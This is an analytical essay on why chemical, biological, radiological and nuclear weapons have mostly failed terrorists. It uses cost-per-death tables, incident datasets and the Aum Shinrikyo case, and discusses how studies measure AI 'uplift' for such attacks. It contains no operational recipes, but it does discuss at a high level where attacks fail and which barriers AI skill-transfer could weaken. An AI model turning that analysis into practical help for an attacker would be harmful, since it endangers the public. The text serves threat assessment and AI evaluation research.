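# Why CBRN weapons remain costly and unreliable for terrorists, and whether AI changes that

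## CBRN weapons, conventional weapons and how to compare them

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people by toxic chemicals, by disease organisms or toxins, by radioactive material, or by a nuclear explosion. Governments developed most of them for war, but non-state actors, meaning groups or individuals without a government's resources, have also sought them. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) cites a University of Maryland database with more than 500 cases since 1990 in which such actors pursued CBRN weapons or tried to use them. Yet terrorists have mostly kept to conventional weapons: firearms, explosives, vehicles, blades, incendiaries and, more recently, armed drones. Terrorism researchers have long disagreed about why, and about whether this will continue. Artificial intelligence has reopened the dispute because a system that answers scientific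 questions might supply skills that these groups have lacked.

### The four kinds of weapon

A chemical weapon injures or kills through the toxic properties of a chemical. These chemicals range from common industrial chemicals to nerve agents developed by armies, and intent separates a weapon from an ordinary product. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner makes, keeps or uses it for a purpose permitted by the treaty banning chemical weapons, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty.

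A biological weapon spreads disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. Toxins are poisons that living things produce. They do not multiply or pass from person to person, and they count as both chemical and biological weapons under the treaties. When the weapon is an organism, who gets infected depends largely on whether the disease is contagious. Anthrax is not contagious, so an attack with it harms only people exposed to the release. A transmissible pathogen, such as the smallpox virus, spreads from person to person after release and could infect people the attacker never came near, including the attacker's own side.

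Radiological weapons expose people or places to radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best known is the dirty bomb, which combines an ordinary explosive with radioactive material. Most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or cause serious illness, and the explosive would cause more injuries than the radiation, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* (2022). The main damage would be panic, contaminated property and the cost of cleanup. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) rates a dirty bomb as more likely than a terrorist nuclear explosion, because the materials are easier to get, but far less deadly.

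A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atoms, and destroys through blast, heat and radiation. The National Academies distinguish a weapon built by a state from an improvised nuclear device, which a group would assemble from stolen weapons-usable material. Either would have millions of times the explosive power of a dirty bomb, according to the NRC.

### The trouble with "weapons of mass destruction"

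Officials and journalists often call CBRN weapons "weapons of mass destruction", or WMD. A United Nations commission defined the term in 1948 to distinguish atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons from the conventional arms in its remit. Its meaning has since changed. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) cites a survey that found more than 40 definitions. It also notes that US criminal law defines the term broadly enough to cover the truck bomb Timothy McVeigh was convicted of using in Oklahoma City.

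His main objection is that the label lumps together weapons with very different effects. Mass destruction is inherent in nuclear weapons and possible but unlikely with biological ones, while the effects of chemical weapons are closer to those of conventional arms. Ackerman and Jacome keep the term but restrict it to attacks whose deaths, disruption or economic damage exceed those of all but the largest conventional attacks. Nuclear weapons always meet this definition, but whether chemical, biological and radiological weapons do depends on the attack. Non-state actors are usually short of money and people, so they are far more likely to plan a small attack that would not qualify, such as a chemical poisoning that puts four people in hospital.

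Ackerman and Jacome distinguish the harm agent (the chemical, organism or radioactive source) from the weapon, which is the agent together with a means of delivering it. Part of the confusion comes from treating possession of the agent as possession of a weapon. States almost always develop the agent and the means of delivery together. A terrorist group may obtain an agent but never develop a way to deliver it, and the scale of the harm depends almost wholly on delivery.

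The worst case remains possible. Ackerman and Jacome rank biological attacks next to nuclear ones in their potential for catastrophe, and Maerli (2000), in *Relearning the ABCs*, thought that biological weapons might match the lethality of a single nuclear weapon, though nobody had proved it on a large scale. Enemark accepts the theoretical possibility but objects to citing it without adding that mass casualties are also the least likely outcome. This disagreement over how to weigh the potential for mass casualties against their low probability continues in later writing about AI and these weapons.

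### Who the attackers are

The chance of reaching the ceiling depends on the attacker. A lone attacker has little money, only one person's skills and nobody to check the work, but also no accomplice who could inform on the plot. Ackerman and Jacome count individuals and small independent cells among the hardest plotters to detect, and attribute 18 of the 38 CBRN cases recorded between 2012 and 2016 to them. A small cell can divide the work, but it still has little money, and each extra member may talk or attract attention.

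An organised group with funds or territory, by contrast, can pay for specialists, keep a project going for years and survive some failures. Ackerman and Jacome cite two successful clandestine engineering projects that used conventional technology: the Provisional IRA's mortars and the submarines that the Colombian guerrillas of the FARC built in jungle camps. They argue that such projects can succeed where a group has resources it will commit for a long time, access to expertise, a safe haven and a culture that values learning. Few groups meet all of these conditions at once.

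A trained insider may work alone but start with the knowledge, materials and authorised access that other attackers would spend years trying to obtain. The standard example is Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom investigators held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. Because of insiders, threats cannot be ranked simply by the size or budget of the group behind them.

The groups that want to use CBRN weapons also tend not to be the ones that are able to. Maerli reports that many specialists at the time thought the groups most likely to attempt unconventional attacks in the United States were the least likely to succeed, because they were small and poor.

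### Expected harm and its price

A fair comparison of weapons considers both how much harm an attack would do if it worked and how likely it is to work. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. The comparison should then weigh that against the money and time the attacker would need and the risk of injury or arrest before the attack. The figures below are invented and describe no real weapon.

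| | Conventional attack | CBRN attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 50% | 2% |
| Deaths if it works | 12 | 200 |
| Expected deaths per attempt | 6 | 4 |
| Cost of one attempt | $10,000 and two months | $50,000 and ten months |
| Expected deaths for $50,000 and ten months | up to 30 | 4 |

The CBRN weapon's maximum harm is more than sixteen times as high, but it is still the worse choice, narrowly on a single attempt and by a wide margin once costs are included. The figure of 30 assumes that the attackers stay alive and free for five attempts, which they often would not, so the true gap lies somewhere between the two comparisons. The CBRN option does worse mainly because of its low chance of success, which falls with every additional step that can go wrong.

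The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. The CBRN weapon matches a single conventional attack in expected deaths if its chance of success rises from 2 to 3 percent, though it would need 15 percent to match spending the full budget on conventional attacks. If success meant 20,000 deaths instead of 200, as it might with a transmissible pathogen, a chance of one in a thousand would give 20 expected deaths, more than three times the figure for one conventional attack. Nobody knows the real probabilities nearly that precisely. People who agree about the history can therefore disagree about the danger because they give different weight to a rare attack with a very large death toll.

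Attackers do not necessarily maximise an average, either. Maerli argues that terrorist groups prefer methods they know to work, because failure can threaten their cohesion or their existence. Such a group would choose the 50 percent chance even if the two averages were equal, though one with apocalyptic beliefs might not. Cronin (2003), in *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use*, a report for the US Congress, adds that many chemical and biological agents are hard to handle safely, and that someone willing to die instantly in an explosion may feel differently about a slow death from smallpox or nerve agent.

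### Fear, disruption and belief

Deaths are the easiest outcome to count, but they are not always what the attacker wants. Cronin judges that chemical and biological agents are generally better at causing anxiety and panic than high casualties, and that a group might use them to damage an economy, show strength, imitate other groups or emulate the technology of states. Ackerman and Jacome attribute the fear to the agents' intangibility, the way they invade the body, their delayed effects and the public's unfamiliarity with them. After the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, most of the people who went to medical facilities had no symptoms of exposure. A dirty bomb that kills nobody but closes a city district for months is a failure if judged by deaths alone, but the attacker might still consider it a success.

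Ackerman and Jacome add status among rival groups and fascination with the weapons as motives. The cult's leader had what they call an almost fetishistic affinity for such weapons. Religious belief can remove restraints, since a group that answers to God may not worry about losing supporters. But, as Cronin points out, these weapons rarely kill many people, so they suit a religious group poorly if its main aim is to kill as many enemies as possible. Maerli notes that a group with a political programme may also repel the people it claims to fight for if it uses mass poisoning.

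These motives can make a CBRN weapon the rational choice for a particular group even where it compares poorly in the table. They do not make the weapon more likely to work, though a much less effective weapon can satisfy some of them, such as the wish to cause alarm.

### What uplift means

Researchers use the word uplift for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the internet and other existing sources. A chatbot's answer can be dangerous but provide little or no uplift, perhaps only saving some time, if any library would have given the same answer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, defines uplift similarly, as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out CBRN misuse relative to public tools alone.

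*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) found that leading organisations define "uplift" in conflicting ways. A RAND paper counts any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the word to bad actors and real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. The baseline also varies, because a control group allowed to use the internet in 2026 has different tools from one in 2023, and participants may secretly use an AI model that they are supposed to do without.

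There is also no agreement on how much uplift counts as large. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer's safety threshold for relying on "material uplift" without defining "material". Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing performance with AI by performance without it, and give a fivefold gain as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. Gupta and colleagues require a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the measuring scale. The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions. A rise in the chance of success from 2 to 10 percent is a fivefold uplift, and would take the CBRN attack in the table from 4 expected deaths to 20, but it is only eight points on a scale of 0 to 100 percent, too few to meet the second rule. A rise from 50 to 62 percent would meet the second rule if statistically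 significant, but is only a 1.24-fold gain.

### Three questions that people confuse

Researchers can test whether an AI system knows more than a search engine turns up by giving it an exam, with no human user involved. A high score is grounds for concern, but it does not establish that anyone could carry out an experiment from beginning to end, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) caution in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

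Uplift proper is whether the system helps a person do more, and measuring it requires human participants. The usual method is a randomized controlled trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to use either the AI or only other sources. Vaccaro and colleagues propose adding a third condition, in which the AI works alone, to reveal cases where the human merely passes on its answer. The task also matters. Most biology studies have asked for written plans or protocols, but Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reserve "real uplift" for cases in which an untrained person becomes able to perform a complex technical task competently. Chan and colleagues find stronger evidence of uplift for computer work than for laboratory work, and expect uplift to vary by actor. Lone attackers mainly gain information and help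 with troubleshooting, while an organised group can combine the same information with its existing staff and facilities. Insiders can get round safeguards built into the model because their access does not depend on the model.

The usual trial design cannot show whether AI changes which weapon a group would choose. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a weapon type, an agent and a target, and then compared the plans. That is a sensible way to measure help with a given task, but it leaves participants no choice of weapon. In Ackerman and Jacome's model of terrorist technology adoption, a group must learn that a technology exists, decide to pursue it and then succeed in acquiring it. They say most groups are conservative and imitative, and never complete all three stages.

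AI may also help with conventional attacks. Suppose it doubles the CBRN attack's chance of success in the table, from 2 to 4 percent. Expected deaths per attempt then rise to 8, more than for the conventional attack. But if the same assistance raises the conventional attack's chance of success from 50 to 70 percent, its expected deaths rise to 8.4, which is still higher. The comparison therefore depends on how much AI helps each kind of attack, and there are arguments both ways about which would gain more. A method that already works half the time has less room to improve, but its tasks are simpler and easier to help with. A single visible success could matter more than either gain, since Ackerman and Jacome expect that one effective CBRN attack, even a lucky one, would persuade other groups that such attacks are feasible.

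## The case that guns and bombs do more harm for less money

Brian Jenkins, an early terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, observed in 1985 that terrorists "appear to be more imitative than innovative". Bruce Hoffman of Georgetown University quotes the remark in The National Interest's *Low-Tech Terrorism* and argues that it still holds. Most attackers use guns or bombs, as they did in the nineteenth century, because both are cheap and easy to use. When groups innovate, they usually adapt something familiar. The September 11 hijackers used airliners as missiles. Armed groups in Colombia took up drones after watching the war in Ukraine and carried out 77 drone attacks in 2024 and 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*.

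Hoffman claims that CBRN weapons have disappointed nearly everyone who tried them, which probably explains why terrorist groups keep to weapons they know. Still, al-Qaeda pursued CBRN weapons for years, and he sees no cause for complacency.

Others reached similar conclusions by examining how governments assess the threat. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, complained that analysts start from a society's weak points, the only part of the problem they know, and then combine the worst cases from many different groups into one projection. Cameron (2000), in *WMD Terrorism in the United States*, objected that American policy was based on the country's vulnerability, with little regard to what terrorists wanted or could do. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, argued in *Assessing the Biological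 Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that officials had systematically exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism. The sceptics start their own assessment with what a weapon costs the attacker and how often it works.

### Cost

Hoffman cites a British parliamentary committee's finding that the London bombings of July 2005 cost less than £8,000, including a trip to Pakistan for training, a rented flat, cars, phones and all the materials. The attack on the destroyer USS Cole in 2000 reportedly cost al-Qaeda no more than $10,000, and the US Navy spent $250 million on repairs. A United Nations monitoring team estimated that the Madrid train bombings of 2004 cost about $10,000. The French finance minister, Michel Sapin, said that the Paris attacks of November 2015 cost at most €30,000. September 11 cost far more, between $400,000 and $500,000 according to the 9/11 Commission.

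| Attack | Reported cost | People killed | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center, 1993 | under $400 (bomb only) | 6 | under $70 |
| USS Cole, 2000 | up to $10,000 | 17 | up to $590 |
| September 11, 2001 | $400,000 to $500,000 | nearly 3,000 | about $130 to $170 |
| Madrid, 2004 | about $10,000 | about 190 | about $50 |
| London, 2005 | under £8,000 | 52 | under £155 |
| Paris, 2015 | up to €30,000 | 130 | up to €230 |

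These figures understate the cost of conventional attacks. The 1993 figure leaves out the vehicle, the rent and the plotters' time. The table also includes only successful attacks, so it omits the money other groups spent on bombings that police prevented. Even so, September 11 cost roughly as much per death as the far smaller attacks, so conventional terrorism did not become less efficient as attacks grew larger.

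The cost of CBRN programmes is much harder to estimate because few groups have run a large one. Commonly cited estimates put Aum Shinrikyo's spending on chemical weapons in the tens of millions of dollars. Its two main sarin attacks killed 20 people, so even at $10 million, the bottom of that range, the cult spent about $500,000 per death. That is well over a thousand times the London figure. One rich and eccentric group is a weak basis for an average, but a programme that cost a hundredth as much could still compare badly on cost per death with every attack in the table, unless it killed many more people.

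Terrorists also need more than money to acquire CBRN weapons. Zanders adapts a model of how states acquire weapons, in which a programme has to cross a series of thresholds, such as securing finance, skills, materials and the leaders' continued support. Crossing each one takes resources the group could have used elsewhere. Some thresholds are higher for terrorists than for governments. A state that lacks a skill can hire a foreign specialist for a few months, but a terrorist group must work in secret, so it has to recruit the specialist as a member and convince them that its cause is just.

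However, much of the expense falls on the first attempt, which weakens the cost argument. *C, B, R, or N* (Tishler 2013) describes research by Ivanova and Sandler, who found that earlier CBRN incidents raised the likelihood of later ones more than any other factor they examined. One explanation is that later attempts cost less once a group has a workshop and has learned how to use it. High initial costs should therefore deter a group that wants a single attack more than one that plans a long campaign.

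### Reliability

A gun buyer gets a weapon that the manufacturer has already tested. The makers of a toxic or infectious weapon cannot be sure that it will harm people until they release it, and a trial release could injure them, make the neighbours ill or leave traces that lead the police to them. If they skip the trial, the attack is the first test. They then learn little if it fails, because they may not be able to tell which part of the weapon went wrong.

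People who make or use CBRN weapons run risks that even governments have failed to control. Hoffman recounts a Japanese army operation in China in 1942 in which biological weapons sickened ten thousand of the army's own soldiers and killed nearly two thousand. A clandestine group usually has worse equipment than a state programme and cannot explain an injury to a hospital without raising suspicion.

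The longer a plot takes, the greater the risk of arrest, because each month brings more purchases, conversations and chances of an accident. Zanders concludes that only a hierarchical, closely integrated and ideologically uniform group could make chemical or biological weapons in large volumes and keep the work secret. Loose networks and small cells could produce small amounts at most. That rules out large-scale production for most of the people who now carry out attacks in Western countries, where lone attackers committed 93 percent of fatal terrorist attacks over the past five years, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace.

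In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, listed 20 tasks that a group would have to complete to build and explode a nuclear bomb. He calculated that a group with an even chance of success at each task would complete all 20 about once in a million tries. With a one in three chance at each task, the odds would be worse than one in three billion.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are guesses, and the result is extremely sensitive to them. With a 90 percent chance at each step, a group would succeed about 12 percent of the time. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, though a group with the skill and discipline to complete the first ten would probably do better than average on the rest. Even so, in any long chain of tasks, help with every step matters far more than help with one. Raising all 20 chances from 50 to 60 percent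 makes success 38 times as likely, though the overall odds would still be only about one in 27,000. The same improvement to a single step makes success only a fifth more likely.

Some plotters have switched from CBRN weapons to conventional ones, as the sceptics would predict. The latest version of the University of Maryland's database of CBRN incidents, described in *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), contains 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, 12 of which led to a conventional plot. But a cell in Sydney in 2017 gave up on a chemical attack, tried and failed to bomb an aircraft, and then went back to chemicals. Binder thinks it possible that many successful conventional attackers first considered CBRN weapons and dropped the idea, though nobody has shown this.

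Conventional plots often fail too. Between 2022 and 2025, security services foiled 68 percent of plots involving only adults and 97 percent of those involving a minor, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. Sceptics need to show only that guns and bombs fail less often than CBRN weapons, and waste less time and money when they do fail.

### Wind, weather and surroundings

A chemical or biological agent released into the open air starts to weaken immediately. A cloud that doubles in length, width and height fills eight times the volume, so a breath taken inside it contains on average an eighth as much of the agent. A change of wind can carry the cloud away from its intended victims. Sunlight, moisture and chemical reactions break down many substances and kill many organisms, and the heavier particles settle on the ground. Streets, buildings and hills redirect the air in ways that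 are hard to predict.

These effects matter because harm depends on the dose each person receives. A moderate fall in concentration can reduce a whole crowd's dose from dangerous to harmless, so the same release can kill many people on one day and nobody on another. In 1990 the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, used gas against a military base, and the wind blew it back over their own lines. Hoffman reports that nobody died and that the Tigers had to break off the attack. Cronin writes that tens of thousands of casualties are possible in theory, but that many such projections assume favourable weather, temperature, dispersal rate and concentration all at once.

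A bomb does its damage in a fraction of a second, so the wind hardly matters. The injuries depend largely on the size of the charge, the distance to the victims and whatever stands between them and the bomb. The attack may still do less harm than planned if the bomb fails to explode or fewer people are nearby than the attackers expected.

Armies with trained chemical troops also had disappointing results. Gas caused only 5 percent of casualties in the First World War despite its extensive use, and chemical weapons accounted for less than 1 percent of Iranian deaths in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, by Hoffman's figures. But soldiers often had masks and some training, which civilians lack, so this is stronger evidence that air is an unreliable carrier than of how an unprotected crowd would fare. The argument also doesn't fully cover transmissible pathogens, which can keep spreading after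 the cloud has gone.

### Lethality

Researchers' counts of CBRN attacks differ in method, but all are small beside the total for terrorism. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* found that 292 of 156,772 terrorist incidents, or 0.19 percent, involved chemical weapons. For biological agents, Hoffman relies on a survey by Seth Carus of the US National Defense University. The survey covers terrorists, government operatives, ordinary criminals and the mentally ill. In about 200 incidents, Carus found no more than ten deaths and fewer than a thousand illnesses. Most cases were poisonings of specific people. In a single attack in Oregon in 1984, the Rajneesh cult contaminated restaurant food and made 751 people ill, but nobody died.

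| Count | Period | Events | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database, chemical incidents | 1970–2015 | 292 | about 7 per incident |
| Carus's survey of bioterrorism and biocrime, as Hoffman reports it | to the time of the survey | about 200 | at most 10 |
| Maryland database, attacks and attempts (Binder) | 1990–2024 | 284 | 546 from CBRN effects |
| Global Terrorism Index, all weapons | 2025 | 2,944 | 5,582 |

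Terrorists thus killed about ten times as many people in 2025 as CBRN agents are known to have killed in the 35 years the Maryland database covers. Even so, 2025 had the fewest terrorism deaths since the Institute for Economics & Peace's data begin in 2007, about half the peak of 10,882 in 2015. The seven deadliest attacks of 2025 killed 598 people. In describing the 20 deadliest, the Institute mentions gunmen, arson, machetes and a suicide car bomb, but no CBRN weapon.

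Deaths per attack support the sceptics less than total deaths do. The 546 deaths in the Maryland database average 1.9 per attack or attempt, the same as for all terrorism in 2025. By this measure, the average CBRN attack is no less deadly than the average conventional one, because conventional terrorism includes many small attacks that kill one person or nobody. Binder counts 65 CBRN attacks with known deaths from the agent and 28 with too little public information to give a number. Even if all 28 killed someone, two-thirds of CBRN attacks killed nobody through the agent.

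The largest conventional attacks have killed far more people than the largest chemical or biological ones, and many have killed a hundred or more. Cronin cites a 1999 study in which the deadliest single chemical or biological attack killed 19 people, and 96 percent of attacks killed or injured three people or fewer. Ten gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, the year's deadliest terrorist attack killed more than 1,100 people in 2023, 237 in 2024 and 120 in 2025.

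Most of those precedents come from wars, however. Only 1 percent of terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred outside countries affected by conflict, and armed organisations carried out nearly all of the 20 deadliest attacks. One of them, JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa, can overrun an army base. A lone attacker in Europe cannot do that. Attacks in Western countries, which killed 57 people in 2025, are a fairer comparison. Two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Australia, and an attacker with a truck killed 14 in New Orleans. Each attack killed more people than the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, which killed 13 and was carried out by a large organisation with a laboratory and trained chemists.

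### A different obstacle for each weapon

The obstacle that stops a nuclear plot, unlike a chemical one, is obtaining fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. States produce it in large, guarded plants, and a group without it cannot build a nuclear weapon, however skilled its members are. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version of the Maryland database and found 18 nuclear events between 1990 and 2020, none of which killed or injured anyone.

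Radioactive material is easier to find, because hospitals and industry use it, but scattering it rarely kills people quickly. Tin and colleagues found 57 radiological events with 50 injuries and no deaths.

Attackers used chemicals in 83.5 percent of the 284 attacks and attempts in the Maryland database. But a chemical does not multiply, so the harm is limited by how much of it reaches people. For a large attack, a group has to make or buy a large quantity, store it, move it and release it without being noticed. A small attack largely avoids this problem, which helps to explain why chemical incidents are common and mass-casualty ones are rare.

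A disease organism can multiply, so quantity matters less, but it has to stay alive and infectious through production, storage and release. Ken Alibek, a former Soviet biological weapons scientist quoted by Cameron, said that a virulent culture in a test tube is useless as a weapon until someone has made it stable and predictable: "The manufacturing technique is, in a sense, the real weapon". Binder counts only 28 biological attacks or attempts since 1990, and every one since 2011 has used a toxin. Toxins don't have to be kept alive, but they can't spread as an organism can.

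In *CBRN Terrorism*, Binder and Ackerman (2023) conclude that weapons meant to cause more harm are generally more sophisticated and harder to obtain. Zanders argues that the label "weapons of mass destruction" leads people to imagine a weapon as plausible as a chemical one and as destructive as a nuclear one, though no single weapon is both.

Governments can also enforce some of these obstacles better than others. According to Tishler, controls are tightest for nuclear technology, weaker for chemical, weaker still for radiological, and weakest for biological. If that is right, the barrier to biological weapons depends less on guarded materials than the other barriers do, and more on the attacker's skill. Any technology that supplies skill could therefore weaken that barrier the most.

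### How far to trust the counts

All of these datasets rely on public reports, so they miss plots that nobody discovered or that governments kept secret. Unknown failures would make the true success rate even lower than the recorded one, as the sceptics would expect, but some secret plots might have come closer to success than any public case. Coverage also depends on how openly journalists and courts work. Binder thinks the transparency of the American justice system is the main reason so many of the identified perpetrators operated in the United States.

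Incident counts also depend on definitions, including whether hoaxes count as incidents. In the Monterey WMD Terrorism Database, which Tishler uses, 57 percent of incidents from 1990 to 2011 were biological. In the Maryland database, only 22 percent of events involve a biological agent. Much of the difference probably comes from hoaxes, which Tishler includes because they cause disruption. According to Cronin, hoaxes rose from 25 in 2000 to 603 in 2001, the year of the anthrax letters, while actual chemical and biological incidents fell from 48 to 25.

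The Maryland researchers keep purely criminal cases in a separate file, which lists 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, that caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. They also identify 12 individuals who each killed five or more people, 203 in all. Terrorism statistics leave these 12 out because their motives were criminal. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, so their cases are evidence of what someone with little training can do. They killed about 17 people each on average, which is still a modest number.

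The cause of death in a CBRN attack can be uncertain. Tin and colleagues report 980 deaths for 1990 to 2020, while Binder reports 546 from the same database over a longer period. The gap appears to arise because Binder counts only deaths from CBRN effects, while Tin and colleagues count all fatalities. Attackers in Iraq combined explosives with chlorine in more than a dozen truck bombings between 2007 and 2010, and in attacks like those the explosion may account for many of the dead. If so, the higher figure attributes deaths caused by bombs to chemical weapons, and the lower one is better for comparing CBRN weapons with guns and bombs.

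Averages based on so few serious attacks are unstable. In *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents*, nerve gas accounts for 2.1 percent of the 292 incidents, or about six, with an average of 224 deaths each. Those six incidents caused roughly 1,350 deaths, about two-thirds of the total. Without them, the average for chemical incidents falls from seven deaths to between two and three. The 1,350 deaths are more than twice the Maryland total for every kind of CBRN attack from 1990 to 2024, so the two datasets must differ in which events they include or how deaths are counted. The Maryland database excludes attacks by states, and in a civil war it is often hard to establish who carried out an attack.

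The record is also too short to rule out a biological attack with mass casualties. None of the 28 biological attacks and attempts in the Maryland database came close to killing a hundred people. But if each attempt had a 10 percent chance of doing so, 28 attempts without such a result would still occur about one time in twenty. The true chance could therefore be several percent, even on the generous assumption that the attempts were independent and equally competent. Most were crude, and Binder finds that the people behind CBRN plots generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Their failures are good evidence about unskilled attackers but much weaker evidence about skilled ones.

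Conventional terrorism shows why the worst attack in such a record should not be treated as a ceiling. Hoffman notes that before September 11, 2001, no terrorist attack had killed more than 500 people, and no more than 14 in the twentieth century had killed over 100. An analyst who took the largest past attack as the limit would have underestimated the September 11 death toll by a factor of about six. The hijackers used box cutters and airliners, so the attack still supports the sceptics' argument about the choice of weapon.

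## What happened when groups tried to build CBRN weapons

Incident counts show that most CBRN attacks kill few people. Most of what analysts know about the reasons comes from a handful of groups whose members talked to researchers, stood trial or left records.

| Attempt | Who and with what | When | Deaths from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological | A rich cult with a virologist and a physician | 1990–1993 | None known |
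| Aum Shinrikyo, sarin | The same cult, with trained chemists | 1994–1995 | 20 or 21 |
| Rajneeshees | About a dozen members of a rich commune with its own clinic | 1984 | None (751 ill) |
| Anthrax letters | One government scientist, according to the FBI | 2001 | 5 (17 others ill) |
| Al-Qaeda | Senior leaders with a safe haven and some scientific contacts | mostly before September 2001 | None |
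| Al-Qaeda in Iraq | Experienced bomb-makers with industrial chlorine | 2006–2007 | Few, if any |
| Islamic State | An army holding cities, factories and a university | 2014–2017 | A handful confirmed |

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later took the name Shoko Asahara. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara at first promised to avert an apocalypse, but later tried to start one. The change seems to date from 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Its inner circle had already murdered a member who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer, the lawyer's wife and their baby son. Bleek thinks these crimes made later ones easier and made it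 hard for anyone involved to quit.

The fullest account of the cult's weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) by Yuki, Hough and colleagues, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project and interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people. Much of what is now public about the biological work therefore rests on what these prisoners remembered some fifteen years later.

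Accounts of the cult's spending conflict. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, writes that Aum was willing to spend "millions of dollars" on unconventional weapons, while commonly cited estimates for the chemical work alone are in the tens of millions. James Robertson's figure of hundreds of millions, in a 2011 student essay for E-International Relations, is an estimate of the cult's total assets rather than its weapons spending. Even if Aum spent only a few million dollars, its sarin attacks cost far more per death than the London or Madrid bombings.

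The cult seriously tried to make two biological weapons, botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1990 members released what they took to be the toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. Members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill either, including one who fell into a vat of the material and nearly drowned. In 1993 the cult released what it hoped was anthrax, again without harming anyone. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police took samples but did not test them until after the Tokyo attack two years later.

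Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never had a dangerous organism. Even if it had one, he thinks, production, safety and delivery would probably have defeated it. The head of the biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, and had little practical experience with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the study came out, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Asahara instead decided that American officials had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

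The cult's chemists did better. On 27 June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, in an assassination attempt that killed eight people and harmed more than 500, according to Wikipedia's *Aum Shinrikyo and weapons of mass destruction*. Totals of 20 deaths for the cult's two main sarin attacks leave out a Matsumoto victim who died years later. Injury figures for the Tokyo subway attack of 20 March 1995 vary far more. Ackerman and Jacome say more than 1,000, Zanders says more than 5,500, and the columnist David Ignatius, quoted in Wittes's *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), says 6,252. The higher figures probably include many people who went to hospital without symptoms.

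Danzig's team concluded that chemical weapons are likely to be more accessible than biological ones to groups that want to kill many people. They also judged Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme more capable than the Tokyo attack alone suggests, so the attack's death toll is a poor guide to how much harm the cult could have done.

Aum's own organisation did much to hold it back. The leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from other members' skills. Asahara could order a programme and pay for it at once, but the people he put in charge often judged the work badly and exaggerated their progress to please him. Both programmes had repeated accidents, but the cult did not stop because of them.

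Limited police pressure had a large effect on Aum. According to Ignatius, officers had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons, but no Japanese law specifically banned the manufacture of poison gas. Yet in autumn 1990, police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, not knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

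Analysts still disagree about what to conclude from Aum. Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011) that only luck and the cult's strange internal workings prevented far more deaths. Robertson thinks explosives would almost certainly have killed more people on the subway.

Aum's record with conventional weapons partly supports Bucci. The cult bought Soviet-designed assault rifles, machinery to make its own copies and a military helicopter, and Bleek finds the same short attention span and neglect of technical problems in its conventional weapons work. Some of its failures were therefore due to the cult rather than the kind of weapon, and a better-run group might avoid them. But such a group might also have given up sooner. Aum kept going through years of failure because its leader believed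 in the project, and he also caused much of the bad management.

Danzig's team treats this persistence as the main warning, since Aum's failures came both before and alongside its successes. A CNAS (2011) press release quotes their comparison of the danger from such groups to Russian roulette: "Many chambers in the gun prove to be harmless ..."

### The Rajneeshees

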